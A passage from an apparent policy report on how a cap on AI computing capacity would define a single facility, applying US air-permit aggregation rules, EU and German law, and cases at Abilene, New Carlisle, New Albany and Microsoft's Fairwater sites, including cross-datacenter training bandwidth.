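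The third agency, the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ), lists a single site called the Longhorn Data Center. TCEQ's draft *Federal Operating Permit* names the Abilene Data Center Campus Master Association as the permit holder, not Oracle or OpenAI. Crusoe itself has applied to add generating equipment at the site, and TCEQ's *Plain Language Summary for New Source Review (NSR) Initial Application* gives the same site number as the association's permit. The new equipment may be for Microsoft's buildings, although the summary names no tenant. TCEQ also uses that number for the association's own application to let five existing gas turbines burn diesel for up to 200 hours a year each.

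A shared site number gives a compute regulator a place to start, because someone had to decide that the new equipment belonged to an existing site. But it doesn't mean that Texas has found the two campuses to be one source of pollution.

The association also shows why a regulator shouldn't rely on a form to establish who is in control. *Transfer of Ownership of Longhorn Data Center* (Meszaros, 2025), a set of August 2025 documents sent to TCEQ, transfers the air permits to the association. The form includes a question about whether the new owner is an affiliate of the previous one, and the answer given is no. But the association's responsible official has a Crusoe email address, and the person who signed the form is a Crusoe director. The association may well be legally independent while Crusoe's staff make its decisions.

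Epoch AI lists two data centers at Abilene, one for Oracle and one for Microsoft. Its definition combines nearby buildings that share either a hardware owner or a facility operator. The hardware owners differ, but read literally, the definition might still combine the two data centers, because the Comptroller's register names Lancium, or a company called Lancium Abilene, among the operators of the first eight buildings and as the only operator of the last two. Lancium presumably runs the electrical equipment and has little to do with the servers. A law that used the word "operator" would need to specify which equipment the operator runs.

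### Control as the power to dictate decisions

Air pollution law has dealt with separately owned operations on shared land for decades, mostly at landfills where a second company buys the gas to make electricity or fuel. Disputes are usually about common control, one of the three conditions for combining two operations, because the companies are next to each other and often have the same industry code.

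EPA used to find common control fairly easily, though it has since taken a narrower view. It decided that a landfill and the gas-to-energy plant beside it were under common control, although separate companies ran them. It also argued in a court brief that it could presume common control when the parent company of one facility owned the land under both. Officials looked at shared workers, shared equipment and whether one operation depended on the other.

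Under that approach, Abilene's two campuses would have a fair chance of counting as one. They have the same developer and landowner, and both may depend on Lancium's electrical equipment.

EPA changed its position in April 2018, after Pennsylvania officials asked about Meadowbrook Energy, a company that planned to turn gas from the neighboring Keystone landfill into pipeline fuel. Past decisions could support counting the two sites together or separately. EPA (2018) defined control as the power or authority to dictate another company's decisions, and said that influence over them was not enough. Control can come from ownership, a contract, or a situation in which one company's actions leave the other no choice.

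The letter also limits relevant decisions to those that affect whether an air pollution requirement applies to the other company or whether that company complies with it. Providing security guards for both properties, for example, is irrelevant.

Meadowbrook could refuse Keystone's gas, but Keystone had enough flares to burn all of it, so Keystone could meet its obligations whatever Meadowbrook did. Keystone could change how much gas Meadowbrook received but not how Meadowbrook ran its equipment. EPA advised that the two were not under common control and left the decision to Pennsylvania.

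EPA's main reason was fairness. If the two companies were one source, an official at Keystone would have to certify that Meadowbrook had complied with the law, without access to Meadowbrook's equipment, and could be liable if Meadowbrook had not. The same problem would arise if Oracle had to certify how many chips Microsoft had installed next door.

For a compute cap, the decisions that matter are how many chips to install, whether to switch them on and what to connect them to. Oracle can presumably make most of these decisions in the first eight buildings, and Microsoft in the other two. Lancium and Crusoe limit how many chips can be installed and run through building size and power supply, but they don't choose the chips. They look more like Keystone, which supplied the gas and left the processing to its neighbor.

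It is harder to say whether OpenAI controls Oracle's halls. In a footnote, EPA discusses a company that must accept everything another company produces. EPA concludes that this obligation alone is influence rather than control, as long as the company bound by it still decides how to run its own equipment. By analogy, OpenAI doesn't control Oracle's halls merely by ordering more capacity. But if its contract fixed the number of chips and barred Oracle from removing any, OpenAI could determine whether Oracle complied with the cap. The regulator would have to read the contract to know whether it contains such terms.

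### Equipment that two companies share

In July 2018, Wisconsin officials asked whether a landfill in Janesville and Ameresco, an energy company with a generating station on the landfill's property, should count as one source. Ameresco also ran the equipment that cleaned the landfill's gas, and new federal rules would soon make the landfill responsible for monitoring that equipment. The officials reasoned that the two should be one source because Ameresco could then dictate whether the landfill complied.

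In its October letter, EPA (2018) agreed that Ameresco might control the gas treatment, but not that this made the whole landfill and the whole power station one source, because controlling an activity is different from controlling a company. "Persons under common control" suggests companies that answer to the same central authority, such as two subsidiaries of one parent, although two companies can also qualify if one controls a substantial portion of the other's relevant operations. For example, EPA thought it would stretch the ordinary meaning of "plant" to call two independent manufacturers one source because they share a wastewater facility for convenience.

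Under this reasoning, Oracle and Microsoft would count separately at Abilene even if they shared a substation or cooling plant. EPA lists both letters among its resources for data center developers, so companies planning such campuses probably know the argument.

The Ameresco letter also covers what to do with the shared equipment. EPA advised officials to assign each activity to only one source, because counting it in both would double its emissions on paper. Suppose two companies on the same land have 970,000 and 930,000 H100e, and share a hall of 60,000 that both can use:

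| Treatment of the shared hall | First company (H100e) | Second company (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Count it in both | 1,030,000 | 990,000 |
| Assign it to the first | 1,030,000 | 930,000 |
| Assign it to the second | 970,000 | 990,000 |

The companies would propose the last option because it lets both comply. EPA anticipated this kind of choice and told officials to keep companies from using the flexibility to avoid requirements for major sources. The cap's rules could reduce the problem by assigning a shared hall to whichever company uses more of it, but the regulator would then need usage records.

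### One operator, many installations: the Seveso rules

The European Union's Seveso III Directive of 2012 applies to places with large quantities of dangerous substances, such as refineries and chemical plants. It regulates each establishment, defined as "the whole location under the control of an operator" where dangerous substances are present. An establishment can contain several installations and shared infrastructure. To determine which duties apply, the law adds up the substances across the whole establishment, counting each as a fraction of its own threshold.

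At Abilene, this would combine the eight older halls if Oracle counted as their operator, however many companies own the buildings. Microsoft's halls would be a second establishment. Who counts as the operator is open to some argument, because the definition includes anyone who operates or controls the place, and national law can extend it to anyone with decisive economic power over its technical functioning. Depending on the contracts, that could include OpenAI.

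Under the directive, authorities must still identify establishments so close together that an accident at one could make an accident at another more likely or more serious, which the directive calls domino effects. The operators must then exchange enough information to account for the overall hazard in their safety and emergency plans. Each operator remains responsible for its own site and doesn't have to count its neighbors' chemicals toward its own threshold.

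A similar duty at Abilene would require Oracle and Microsoft to tell each other, and the regulator, about any network link between their halls. Because the two companies compete, the duty would have to limit what they disclose. A cable's capacity and endpoints might be enough, without details of the data it carries.

The Seveso duty to exchange information applies only to establishments that already exceed the directive's lower threshold, a gap that a compute cap should avoid. If the equivalent duty started only at a cap of 1 million H100e, two neighbors with 900,000 each could connect their halls without telling anyone. A reporting threshold of perhaps 100,000 would cover both.

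### One installation, several operators: English permits

English environmental permits treat the boundary of an installation and who runs it as separate questions, which the other tests combine. The Environmental Permitting Regulations of 2016 define an installation as a stationary technical unit where someone carries out a regulated activity, together with directly associated activities on the same site. If different companies run different parts of one installation, each needs a permit for its own part.

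A regulator can therefore treat a place as a single installation without making one company answerable for everything in it. This would suit Abilene if the campuses turned out to be technically connected, for instance by a shared power plant or network. The regulator could then count all ten halls as one facility and give Oracle and Microsoft separate permits.

However, a cap needs a further rule that ordinary permits often don't, because the companies would be sharing one limited allowance. If the ten halls had 2,500,000 H100e and the cap was 1 million, the law could divide the allowance in at least two ways:

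- In proportion to capacity, Oracle would get about 408,000 H100e and Microsoft about 592,000. Oracle would have to shut down roughly 611,000 H100e because its neighbor had expanded.
- By date of opening, Oracle would get the whole million. Microsoft could not legally switch on a single chip in two buildings with a projected cost of $25.5 billion.

Neither result is attractive. The first would make Oracle's permitted capacity depend on Microsoft's decisions, which is the situation EPA wanted to avoid, but investors could plan around the second if they knew the rule before construction began.

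### Which role each test would pick

The table applies each approach to computing capacity at Abilene. None of these laws was written for that purpose, and the answers depend partly on private contracts.

| Approach | Role that decides | Likely number of facilities |
|---|---|---|
| EPA before 2018 | Landowner or developer, if the halls depend on them | Possibly one |
| Meadowbrook letter | Whoever can dictate how many chips run, probably Oracle and Microsoft | Two |
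| Ameresco letter | The same, with shared equipment assigned to one side | Two |
| Seveso establishment | Operator of the halls, probably Oracle and Microsoft | Two, with a duty to share information |
| English installation | None for the boundary; each operator for its own permit | One if technically connected, otherwise two |

The air permits at Abilene lead to a different answer because they cover different equipment. The association and Crusoe applied because they are responsible for the turbines. The Meadowbrook test would identify whoever controls the generators when applied to pollution, and whoever controls the chips when applied to computing. A compute law that used the phrase "common control" without specifying what must be controlled could regulate the landlord instead of whoever controls the chips.

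### New Albany: neighbors without a common landlord

Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and Google all have sites in or around the New Albany business park in Ohio. Unlike the tenants at Abilene, they developed their main campuses separately, so a count by landowner, developer, chip owner or user would usually treat the four companies separately. The main exceptions are colocation buildings, such as those Vantage and QTS own, which house Meta's chips.

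If a cap counted all chips inside the park's perimeter, Meta would use most of the allowance. Meta's Prometheus, with 770,000 H100e in late November 2026, would leave 230,000 H100e for Amazon, Microsoft and Google together, which is less than the capacity of two average Stargate buildings at Abilene. Prometheus's projected growth would use up the rest by July 2028.

Counting by controller has the opposite result. Each of the four companies could have 1 million H100e, for a total of 4 million in one business park. More companies could join them, each with its own allowance.

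Lawmakers could try to distinguish the two places by counting everything on land with a common owner or developer as one facility. The ten halls at Abilene would then be one facility, and the four companies' sites in New Albany would be four separate facilities. But the distinction would depend on property deals that have little to do with computing. For instance, Lancium could sell Microsoft the land under its halls, and Crusoe could transfer the buildings to it, without changing anything inside them.

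The landlord's ownership could also change. Pau and Vaughan report in *Power Developer Behind OpenAI’s Stargate Data Center Is In Talks* that Lancium has been in talks with major technology companies about selling a stake. If one of Lancium's tenants took control of it, that tenant would control land and electrical equipment that a competitor relied on. A count by landowner would then attribute the competitor's chips to that tenant. Under the Meadowbrook letter, the attribution would depend on whether the new owner could dictate how many chips the competitor ran or could only make power more expensive.

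### Counting by controller

The best argument for counting by controller is that the company responsible for a violation can also correct it. Oracle can remove chips from its own halls but not from Microsoft's. A neighbor's expansion also doesn't count against a company's cap, so a developer can estimate its future allowance without guessing what others will build on the next plot.

An obvious objection is that companies can easily rearrange control. Oracle could sell the chips in two buildings to an investment company and lease them back. On paper, Oracle would own about 764,000 H100e and the investor 255,000, although the same staff would run the same machines. Special-purpose companies are already common in this business. The Comptroller's register includes several for the cloud company CoreWeave, such as Coreweave Compute Acquisition Co. III.

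The Meadowbrook definition deals with most of this, because it bases control on the power to dictate decisions, whether through ownership or contract. If Oracle still decided which chips to run, those chips would count as Oracle's. EPA also warned against using its new interpretation to split one source artificially. Control would still be hard to prove, because the relevant terms are in confidential leases and service contracts. A cap could require companies to submit those contracts, and could presume that whoever operates the chips controls them.

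A real sale to an independent company is harder to deal with. If Oracle sold two halls to a competitor that then used them for its own work, the halls would correctly count as separate under the controller test. But the competitor could later rent the capacity to OpenAI, and one user would again have more than 1 million H100e on one campus. To prevent this, the law would have to combine halls that share either a user or a chip owner.

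### Counting everything inside a perimeter

Supporters of a perimeter count can point out that the companies involved at Abilene have changed often, while the location of the buildings has not. Within about two years, the first campus went from a planned chain of leases through Microsoft to an arrangement between Oracle and OpenAI, and the expansion went from Oracle and OpenAI to Microsoft. A perimeter is also easier to inspect, and it covers chips that separate owners could later connect with a short cable.

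However, a perimeter count can make one company's legal capacity depend on another's, as in New Albany. It could also encourage the first company in an area to build early and keep competitors out. Allocating the allowance by opening date, as in the second option for Abilene, would strengthen that incentive.

The choice of perimeter can be as arbitrary as the choice of controller. All ten buildings at Abilene are within 0.9 miles of the point Baxtel uses for the campus, so even a fairly small circle would include both tenants. A circle with a radius of 10 kilometers (6.2 miles) would also include a small data center at a regional education office 5.74 miles away. That data center would add little to the total capacity, but its operator could need the regulator's permission to add a server.

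Supporters could answer that a perimeter doesn't have to be a circle, and that small sites can be exempt. They could also accept separate allowances for unconnected neighbors and use the perimeter only for reporting. Under this rule, Oracle and Microsoft would count separately at Abilene, but each would have to declare its chips and any link to the other's halls. If they connected their networks for joint work, the regulator would add their totals.

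This compromise depends on finding the link and distinguishing a connection built for joint training from the ordinary internet connections that neighboring data centers also have.

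## Do later phases count with earlier ones?

Amazon owns the chips at its campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, and one customer, Anthropic, uses them, so the campus raises few of the ownership questions that Abilene does. Its buildings are separated mostly by time. The first seven opened in 2025 and the last may open in 2028, so a per-site cap needs a rule for whether the later buildings count with the earlier ones.

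Companies build in phases because a large campus takes years to finish and completed halls can earn money in the meantime. Power often arrives in steps too, and a hall that opens later can have newer chips.

### New Carlisle, phase by phase

The plan has changed several times. IEDC (2024), the state's economic development agency, announced an $11 billion campus in April 2024. In October 2025, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported seven open buildings and 23 to come. Baxtel's *Amazon*, a trade listing, now lists 32 buildings in total, nine on a northern site and the rest on a southern one.

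The dates and capacities below are estimates from Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*. Each total includes the rows above it.

| Buildings | Site | Air permit | Operating from | Total H100e | Total IT power (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | North | January 2025 | June 2025 | 300,000 | 398 |
| 8 to 11 | South | May 2025 | December 2025 | 471,000 | 626 |
| 12 to 16 | South | May 2025 | March 2026 | 686,000 | 910 |
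| 17 and 18 | North | January 2025 | October 2026 | 818,000 | 1,037 |
| 19 to 32 | South | Filed May 2026 | March 2028 (projected) | 1,746,000 | 1,925 |

Amazon's account, as reported by Baxtel, implies that the campus had about 300,000 H100e in November 2026, not 818,000. Baxtel says Amazon Web Services (AWS) confirmed that month that seven northern buildings were operating and that the other two would follow in the first half of 2027. On the southern site, all nine first-phase buildings were complete, but AWS expected eight to go live within weeks and the ninth in early 2027.

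Epoch AI dated the later buildings partly by a rule of thumb that a hall starts running about five months after its roof is complete. AWS knows which halls are running, so its account is probably more accurate, although it comes secondhand through a trade listing.

### Installed, permitted or planned

A cap of 1 million H100e could apply to any of three quantities at New Carlisle, and only the full plan exceeds it.

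| What the cap tests | Buildings | H100e | Result under a cap of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed, by AWS's account | 7 | 300,000 | Complies |
| Installed, by Epoch AI's estimate | 18 | 818,000 | Complies |
| Buildings with an air permit | 18 | 818,000 | Complies |
| Full plan | 32 | 1,746,000 | 746,000 over |

Installed capacity is what a developer can use, but a regulator who checks only installed capacity learns of a breach after the company has paid for the buildings. Epoch AI projects that New Carlisle will cost $72.9 billion in total, and few governments would find it easy to order a company to leave half of such a site unused.

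Testing the full plan avoids this, but plans are uncertain. Baxtel notes that Amazon has said the final count for the last 14 buildings can change, and that the county expects little construction on them before spring 2027. A company that knew its plans would count against the cap could also announce one phase at a time.

Permitted capacity falls in between. A permit comes before the spending and binds the company, but existing permits cover pollution rather than chips. The northern air permit, in the Indiana Department of Environmental Management's *Notice of Decision* (2025), lists 234 large backup generators of 2.75 megawatts each, or about 644 megawatts in total. A regulator could use that figure to estimate how much computing equipment the site can support, but not which chips Amazon will install.

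A company can also build something different from what its permit allows. The local radio station WVPE (2026) reported in June that Amazon had installed two 1,600-kilowatt generators where the state had approved 1,500-kilowatt ones. Amazon had also started equipment without first filing an affidavit of construction. The extra 200 kilowatts hardly matter, but a compute permit would need a filing like that affidavit to show what the company had installed.

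The northern permit contains a method that a compute cap could also use. Without limits, the site's generators could emit about 1,845 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. Amazon accepted an enforceable limit of 249.37 tons, just below the 250 at which stricter federal review begins. Likewise, a campus with room for 1.7 million H100e could comply by accepting a binding limit of 1 million.

Under federal air rules, if a company later loosens such a limit and the change makes the site a major source, the site has to go through the review it avoided, as though construction had not yet begun. A similar rule under a compute cap would stop a developer from promising to leave halls empty and then asking to fill them because they already exist.

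### Indiana's two sites

IDEM treated the northern and southern sites as separate sources of pollution, which affects how later phases are counted with earlier ones. The sites are about 0.87 miles apart at the closest point, with two privately owned properties between them. IDEM also relied on Amazon's information that each site would have its own generators, fuel, water treatment, managers and employees.

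Residents objected. One of them, Steve Francis, wrote that high-speed fiber linked the sites, which provided the same data services, and that Amazon had argued in a water permit dispute that the sites were connected and one permit covered both. IDEM did not change its decision. The northern site was only 0.63 tons below the threshold, so almost any emissions from the southern site would have pushed the total over it if the two had counted as one source.

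Buildings that touch are easier to classify. IDEM wrote that two buildings then planned for the southern site would share a permit and count as one source. IDEM's *Notice of 30-Day Period for Public Comment* (September 2026) treated two more generators there as a change to the existing source. IDEM's *Notice of 30-Day Period for Public Comment* for Google's Fort Wayne campus did the same for new generators and cooling towers.

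If a compute cap followed Indiana's boundary, the northern site would have 432,000 H100e when complete. On Epoch AI's dates, the southern site would grow from 386,000 to 1,314,000 H100e by March 2028, exceeding the cap by 314,000. The last phase would cause that breach only if the regulator counted it together with the nine buildings already there.

### Project aggregation in US air law

US air law has a separate test for whether several changes at one source count as one project. An existing major source needs a new review if a change raises its emissions significantly, which for nitrogen oxides means by at least 40 tons a year. A factory that adds two production lines, each emitting 30 tons a year, could avoid review by presenting them as two projects.

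Under the project aggregation policy EPA set out in January 2009, officials should combine nominally separate changes if they are "substantially related", either technically or economically. Signs of this include joint planning, a shared budget and equipment that works together. Two changes can also be related if each could run alone but would be much less useful without the other. Changes are not substantially related just because they serve the plant's general purpose or happen at about the same time.

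The policy includes a rebuttable presumption that changes three or more years apart are separate. The period runs from one approval to the next, or from the start of construction if no permit is needed. EPA did not set a presumption that changes less than three years apart are related, so officials still have to show that they are.

The policy took almost ten years to come into force. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, asked EPA to reconsider it, and EPA put it on hold within weeks. EPA proposed to revoke the policy in 2010, but in November 2018 it decided to keep its 2009 interpretation, including the three-year presumption, and ended the hold. States that run their own approved programs do not have to adopt the interpretation.

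EPA now points data center developers to both actions. Gibson Dunn lists timing, financial treatment, statements by industry representatives and interdependence among the factors in the 2018 decision. At New Carlisle, the two issued permits are about three months apart and Amazon filed for the next phase in May 2026, so the presumption would probably not help Amazon. But project aggregation applies only within one source, so it would not combine the northern site with the southern one.

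The policy fits a cap poorly because it measures the size of a change. Federal rules let a minor source make an addition without major-source review if the addition would not be a major source by itself. A compute cap with the same rule would let a campus of 900,000 H100e add another 900,000.

### The EU rule against splitting

European Union law requires an environmental assessment before authorities approve projects likely to have significant effects. Member states may set size thresholds for many types of project, which gives developers a reason to stay just below them.

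In *Commission v Ireland* (C-392/96), decided in 1999, the European Commission challenged Irish assessment thresholds of 70 hectares for new forests and 50 hectares for peat extraction. The forestry threshold included adjacent land that the same applicant had planted in the previous three years, but several developers could plant next to each other and each stay below 70 hectares. Ireland did not dispute that no peat project had ever been assessed, although machines had greatly intensified extraction and bogs were disappearing.

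The Court of Justice ruled against Ireland. A country may set thresholds, but it has to make sure developers cannot defeat the law's purpose by splitting projects. It also has to consider the cumulative effect of projects that are each too small to qualify.

*Ecologistas en Acción-CODA* (C-142/07), decided in 2008, concerned Madrid's M-30 ring road. The city divided a large reconstruction, called "Madrid calle 30", into more than a dozen projects. An environmental group challenged the approvals, and a Madrid court asked the Court of Justice whether the assessment rules covered work on urban roads.

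The Court of Justice answered that they could, and that splitting a project must not let all its parts avoid assessment. It left the Madrid court to decide whether the parts belonged together, based especially on their proximity, similarities and interactions.

Neither ruling sets a time limit after which a later phase counts as separate, and neither depends on proof that anyone meant to evade the law. This makes the rule hard to escape by waiting, but it also gives a developer little certainty about a building added ten years later for a different customer. Losing a case has milder consequences here than it would under a cap, because the developer has to carry out an assessment but may still get to build. Courts might read such a broad standard more cautiously if it could close a data center.

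### Section 24 of Germany's Renewable Energy Sources Act

Germany's rule for renewable power plants depends on timing instead. Small plants can receive a payment set by law, while larger ones generally have to win an auction, so developers gain by splitting a large plant into small ones. The general auction threshold for solar is 1 megawatt.

Section 24 of the act, in its 2023 version, treats several plants as one, whoever owns them, if they meet these conditions:

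- They are on the same plot or otherwise in immediate proximity.
- They use the same type of renewable energy, and their payment depends on their size.
- They start operating within 12 consecutive calendar months.

Ground-mounted solar plants are also subject to a wider test. They count together if they are in the same municipality, their outer edges are no more than 2 kilometers apart, and they start within 24 consecutive calendar months. Some types of plant, such as certain rooftop systems, have their own rules.

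The combined size applies only to the plant that started most recently. If a developer opens one 700-kilowatt plant in January and another beside it in June, the June plant counts as part of a 1,400-kilowatt installation, while the January plant keeps its original terms. Under a compute cap, the same rule would put the burden on whoever opens the latest building, and owners of earlier buildings could rely on their first approval.

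### Four buildings over five years

Suppose a company plans four neighboring buildings from the start, each with 400,000 H100e, under a cap of 1 million H100e per site. The buildings are in one municipality, well within 2 kilometers of each other. They share a substation and run joint training jobs, and the company receives approval for each building a year before it opens. The table shows the total compute that each rule would compare with the cap as each building opens, if the rule applied to computing.

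| Rule | A: January 2027 | B: September 2027 | C: October 2028 | D: January 2032 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in operation | 400,000 | 800,000 | 1,200,000 | 1,600,000 |
| EPA's project aggregation | 400,000 | 800,000 | 1,200,000 | 400,000, unless someone rebuts the presumption |
| EU rule against splitting | 1,600,000 | 1,600,000 | 1,600,000 | 1,600,000 |
| Section 24, 12 months | 400,000 | 800,000 | 400,000 | 400,000 |
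| Section 24, 24 months | 400,000 | 800,000 | 1,200,000 | 400,000 |

The EU row assumes that the authority knows the full plan and treats it as one project, so the company would have a problem before it opened anything. Under EPA's policy, the same plan could help someone rebut the presumption for Building D, because joint planning is evidence that changes are related.

With the 12-month window, the company never breaches the cap, although it ends up with 1,600,000 H100e on one campus. With the 24-month window, it could make Building C lawful by delaying it from October 2028 to January 2029, when Building A would drop out of the count. Under EPA's policy, the delay would have to last until at least January 2030. Waiting is a serious disadvantage while the largest sites are growing so fast, but the company could build elsewhere in the meantime.

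The time windows make more sense in the laws they come from, because Germany sets a plant's payment terms when it starts operating and EPA measures one change at a time. There is no obvious reason for a cap on capacity to stop counting a building that is still running. Once the law treats two buildings as being on the same site, the regulator can add up their capacity.

Timing is more useful as evidence when the boundary is in doubt, such as when a company opens a second campus a few miles away. FERC uses it this way in Order 872.

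New Carlisle shows the danger of a window. By Epoch AI's dates, and with the northern and southern sites treated as one place, the count under the 12-month rule would be 686,000 H100e in March 2026, 518,000 in October 2026 and 928,000 in March 2028. The count would never exceed 1 million, even with 1,746,000 H100e in operation.

Under the 24-month rule, the total would be 1,060,000 H100e in March 2028, only 60,000 over the cap. If AWS's account is right and the nine southern buildings open in late 2026 and early 2027, they fall inside the same window, and the total rises to about 1,446,000. The law would have to define when a building "opens", because the date could change a company's allowance by several hundred thousand H100e.

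### New chips in old buildings

An operator can also add computing capacity without building anything, by installing newer chips. In Epoch AI's figures, the first 16 buildings at New Carlisle have about 754 H100e per megawatt of IT power. The last 14, which Epoch AI assumes will use Amazon's newer Trainium3 chips, would have about 1,045, or 39 percent more.

If Amazon refitted the first 16 buildings with the newer chips and kept their power the same, the calculation would be:

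910 megawatts × 1,045 H100e per megawatt ≈ 951,000 H100e

This increase of 265,000 H100e would take the 18 buildings in Epoch AI's current estimate from 818,000 to about 1,083,000 H100e, past a cap of 1 million, with no new land or buildings. The older halls might need further work to suit the newer chips, since Epoch AI describes the campus as cooled directly by air. But Amazon would not have to fully match the newer halls, because a 27 percent gain in the first 16 buildings would be enough to exceed the cap.

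A cap that copied its trigger from any of the three laws would not reliably cover chip replacements at an existing site. EPA's rules cover physical changes to existing equipment only if emissions rise, and new chips on the same power supply may require no change to the generators. In a 2011 case about Brussels Airport, the Court of Justice held that renewing an operating permit is not a "project" if no works alter the site. Replacing servers inside a hall would probably not count as a project either.

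The German act comes closest. Under section 38b, replacement solar panels keep the old panels' starting date up to the old capacity, and any extra capacity counts as new. Under the same rule, 686,000 H100e at New Carlisle would keep their original dates and 265,000 would get the date of the refit. But with a 12-month window, the extra 265,000 could still pass as a small new project.

The cap would work better if any increase in computing capacity, whether from a new building or new chips, triggered a fresh count of the whole facility. Counts would also have to be frequent, because an operator who knew the date of an annual count could reduce capacity beforehand and restore it afterward. Epoch AI's estimates for Colossus 1 show a similar dip, from about 280,000 H100e in July 2025 to 210,000 in September and back to 280,000 in November, though this may reflect revised estimates rather than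 moved chips.

Refits also raise a smaller problem, because old and new chips may be in the building at the same time. If Amazon brought in all the replacements before removing anything, the first 16 buildings would briefly hold about 1,637,000 H100e. That would breach a rule that counts every chip on the premises. Counting only chips with power and a network connection would allow the swap, but the regulator would then need to know where the old chips went, because Amazon could install them in the next hall.

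## Do distant sites joined by dedicated fiber count as one?

Microsoft's two Fairwater sites, in Wisconsin and Atlanta, are roughly 700 miles (1,130 kilometers) apart, according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?* Every distance rule discussed so far would count them separately. But Microsoft has connected them with its own fiber network so that they can train one model together. They could therefore count as a single facility under a connection test. Whether they should depends on what the link between two sites must carry.

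### What the link must carry

When companies train a model across distant sites, they mostly divide the training data among the sites. Each site keeps a full copy of the model, processes its share of a batch, and calculates how the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior, should change. The sites then exchange and average these updates so that all copies stay identical, and start the next batch.

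*Multi-Datacenter Training* (Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros, 2024) points out that every chip has to wait for the others before continuing, so one chip that runs 10 percent slower slows the whole run by 10 percent. A slow link between sites also leaves chips at both ends waiting.

To a first approximation, each exchange takes:

exchange time ≈ data volume ÷ bandwidth + 2 × distance × 5 microseconds per kilometer

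The first part is the time needed to send the data. The second is the round-trip signal delay at the speed of light in glass fiber. The formula leaves out switches, transmission errors and detours in the cable's route.

Suppose two sites exchange updates for a model with 1 trillion parameters. At 2 bytes per parameter, the updates total 2 terabytes, or 16 terabits.

| Bandwidth | Sites 10 km apart | Sites 1,000 km apart |
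|---|---|---|
| 100 Gbit/s | 160.0001 seconds | 160.01 seconds |
| 100 Tbit/s | 0.1601 seconds | 0.17 seconds |

The faster link saves almost 160 seconds per exchange, while moving the sites 990 kilometers closer together saves a hundredth of a second.

How much these times slow training depends on how long the chips compute between exchanges. If they compute for 5 seconds, the fast link adds about 3 percent to the training time at 1,000 kilometers, while the slow link makes the run 33 times as long. If they compute for an hour, even the slow link adds only about 4 percent. These are worst cases, because chips can start sending some updates while still calculating others.

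Experts have disagreed about how much signal delay matters. In 2024, Patel and colleagues thought the round trip of about 43 milliseconds between the US coasts would be hard to overcome in standard synchronous training. According to a listener's notes, *Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer interviewed by Dwarkesh Patel* (2025), Google's Jeff Dean said a few months later that the company already trained synchronously across data centers, and that a 50-millisecond delay was tolerable if each step took a couple of seconds and there was enough bandwidth.

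The formula supports Dean as long as the sites exchange updates only once per step, since 43 milliseconds is less than 1 percent of 5 seconds. The delay would add up if distant chips had to exchange data many times within a step. Google avoided this when training Gemini Ultra by splitting each copy of the model only among chips in the same large group and exchanging updates between groups (*Gemini*, 2023).

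There is therefore no convenient physical distance limit for a connection test. Even between opposite sides of the Earth, about 20,000 kilometers apart, the signal delay would be about 0.2 seconds, or 4 percent of a 5-second step.

### Epoch AI's plan for 23 sites

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a much larger hypothetical case, a 10-gigawatt training run across 23 data centers in the eastern United States. Each data center would be near a gas plant with roughly 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity, and a 4,800-kilometer ring of fiber would connect the sites.

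The model would have 72 trillion parameters, and training would take 100 days. The researchers assumed that the chips would process 1.1 billion tokens (small pieces of text) per step, which gives about 1.8 million steps of roughly 5 seconds. They allowed each exchange to add at most 5 percent, or 250 milliseconds. With links of 6 petabits (6,000 terabits) per second between neighboring sites, the exchange fits:

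72 trillion parameters × 16 bits ≈ 1.15 petabits

1.15 petabits ÷ 6 petabits per second ≈ 0.19 seconds

0.19 seconds + 0.024 seconds of signal delay ≈ 0.22 seconds

Each link would have 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic cable. Even so, Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost only $410 million, compared with about $90 billion to build the data centers and $150 billion for the server racks.

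The result depends heavily on the number of tokens per step, which Epoch AI extrapolated from other research to be 1.1 billion. The developers of DeepSeek v3 used at most 63 million. With 110 million, each step would take about half a second, and the exchange could add up to 45 percent to the training time.

Epoch AI also notes that long links can fail, complicate scheduling, and require permits in several states. Its researchers expect companies to prefer large single campuses and to spread out only when they can't get enough power in one place.

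Under a cap of 1 million H100e, the boundary rule would decide whether such a network is legal. By Epoch AI's figures for racks and power, the largest site would have about 720,000 H100e, so every site would comply if counted separately. If the connected sites counted as one, their total of about 9.3 million H100e would be more than nine times the cap.

### Microsoft's Fairwater sites

The Atlanta site began operating in October 2025. Microsoft says it built some of the fiber between its AI sites and repurposed some it had acquired years earlier. It put the second site so far from the first because land and power were available there.

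*multicluster training*, a reference page on the technique, quotes Microsoft executive Scott Guthrie as saying in 2025 that the network supports up to 400 terabits of bandwidth. Guthrie did not specify whether he meant one link or the whole network. If all of that bandwidth were available between Wisconsin and Atlanta, the 2-terabyte exchange would take about 0.05 seconds. With a tenth of it, the exchange would take about 0.41 seconds, or 8 percent of a 5-second step.

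Each GPU inside a Fairwater site has a connection of 800 gigabits per second, so the 400-terabit-per-second link between the two sites could carry traffic from only 500 GPUs sending at full speed. Microsoft designed each site for hundreds of thousands of GPUs. The two sites are therefore much less tightly connected than the racks within either one, although the link appears fast enough to exchange updates once per training step.

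Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* estimates 446,000 H100e at that site as of July 2026. It projects 889,000 when a second building opens in February 2027, and 4,528,000 when nine more open in May 2028. The dates are uncertain. WisBusiness' *Microsoft brings online ‘world’s most powerful supercomputer’ in Mount Pleasant* (2026) reports that Microsoft expects its "second facility" there in 2028, which could mean the second building or a later group of buildings. Casey's *Microsoft Shrinks Data Center Count, Grows Footprint In Mount Pleasant* (2026) reports that in October 2026 village planners backed a revised plan with fewer buildings but more than 5.8 million square feet.

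The link to Atlanta would matter most before the big expansion. With 446,000 H100e in Wisconsin, the two sites together would exceed a cap of 1 million if Atlanta had more than 554,000. Once the second Wisconsin building opened, 111,000 in Atlanta would be enough. By mid-2028 Wisconsin alone would have more than four times the cap, so the link would affect only the size of the excess.

### Google's groups of campuses

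Google has trained models across several data centers since at least 2023, when it trained Gemini Ultra this way. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes a run on several groups of 8,960 TPUs, Google's own AI chips, in multiple data centers. Google's reports on the two models don't give the distances between the data centers. Epoch AI suspects that the Gemini 2.5 chips were in two to four nearby buildings, possibly all in New Albany, so the phrase "multiple datacenters" is not evidence of long-distance training.

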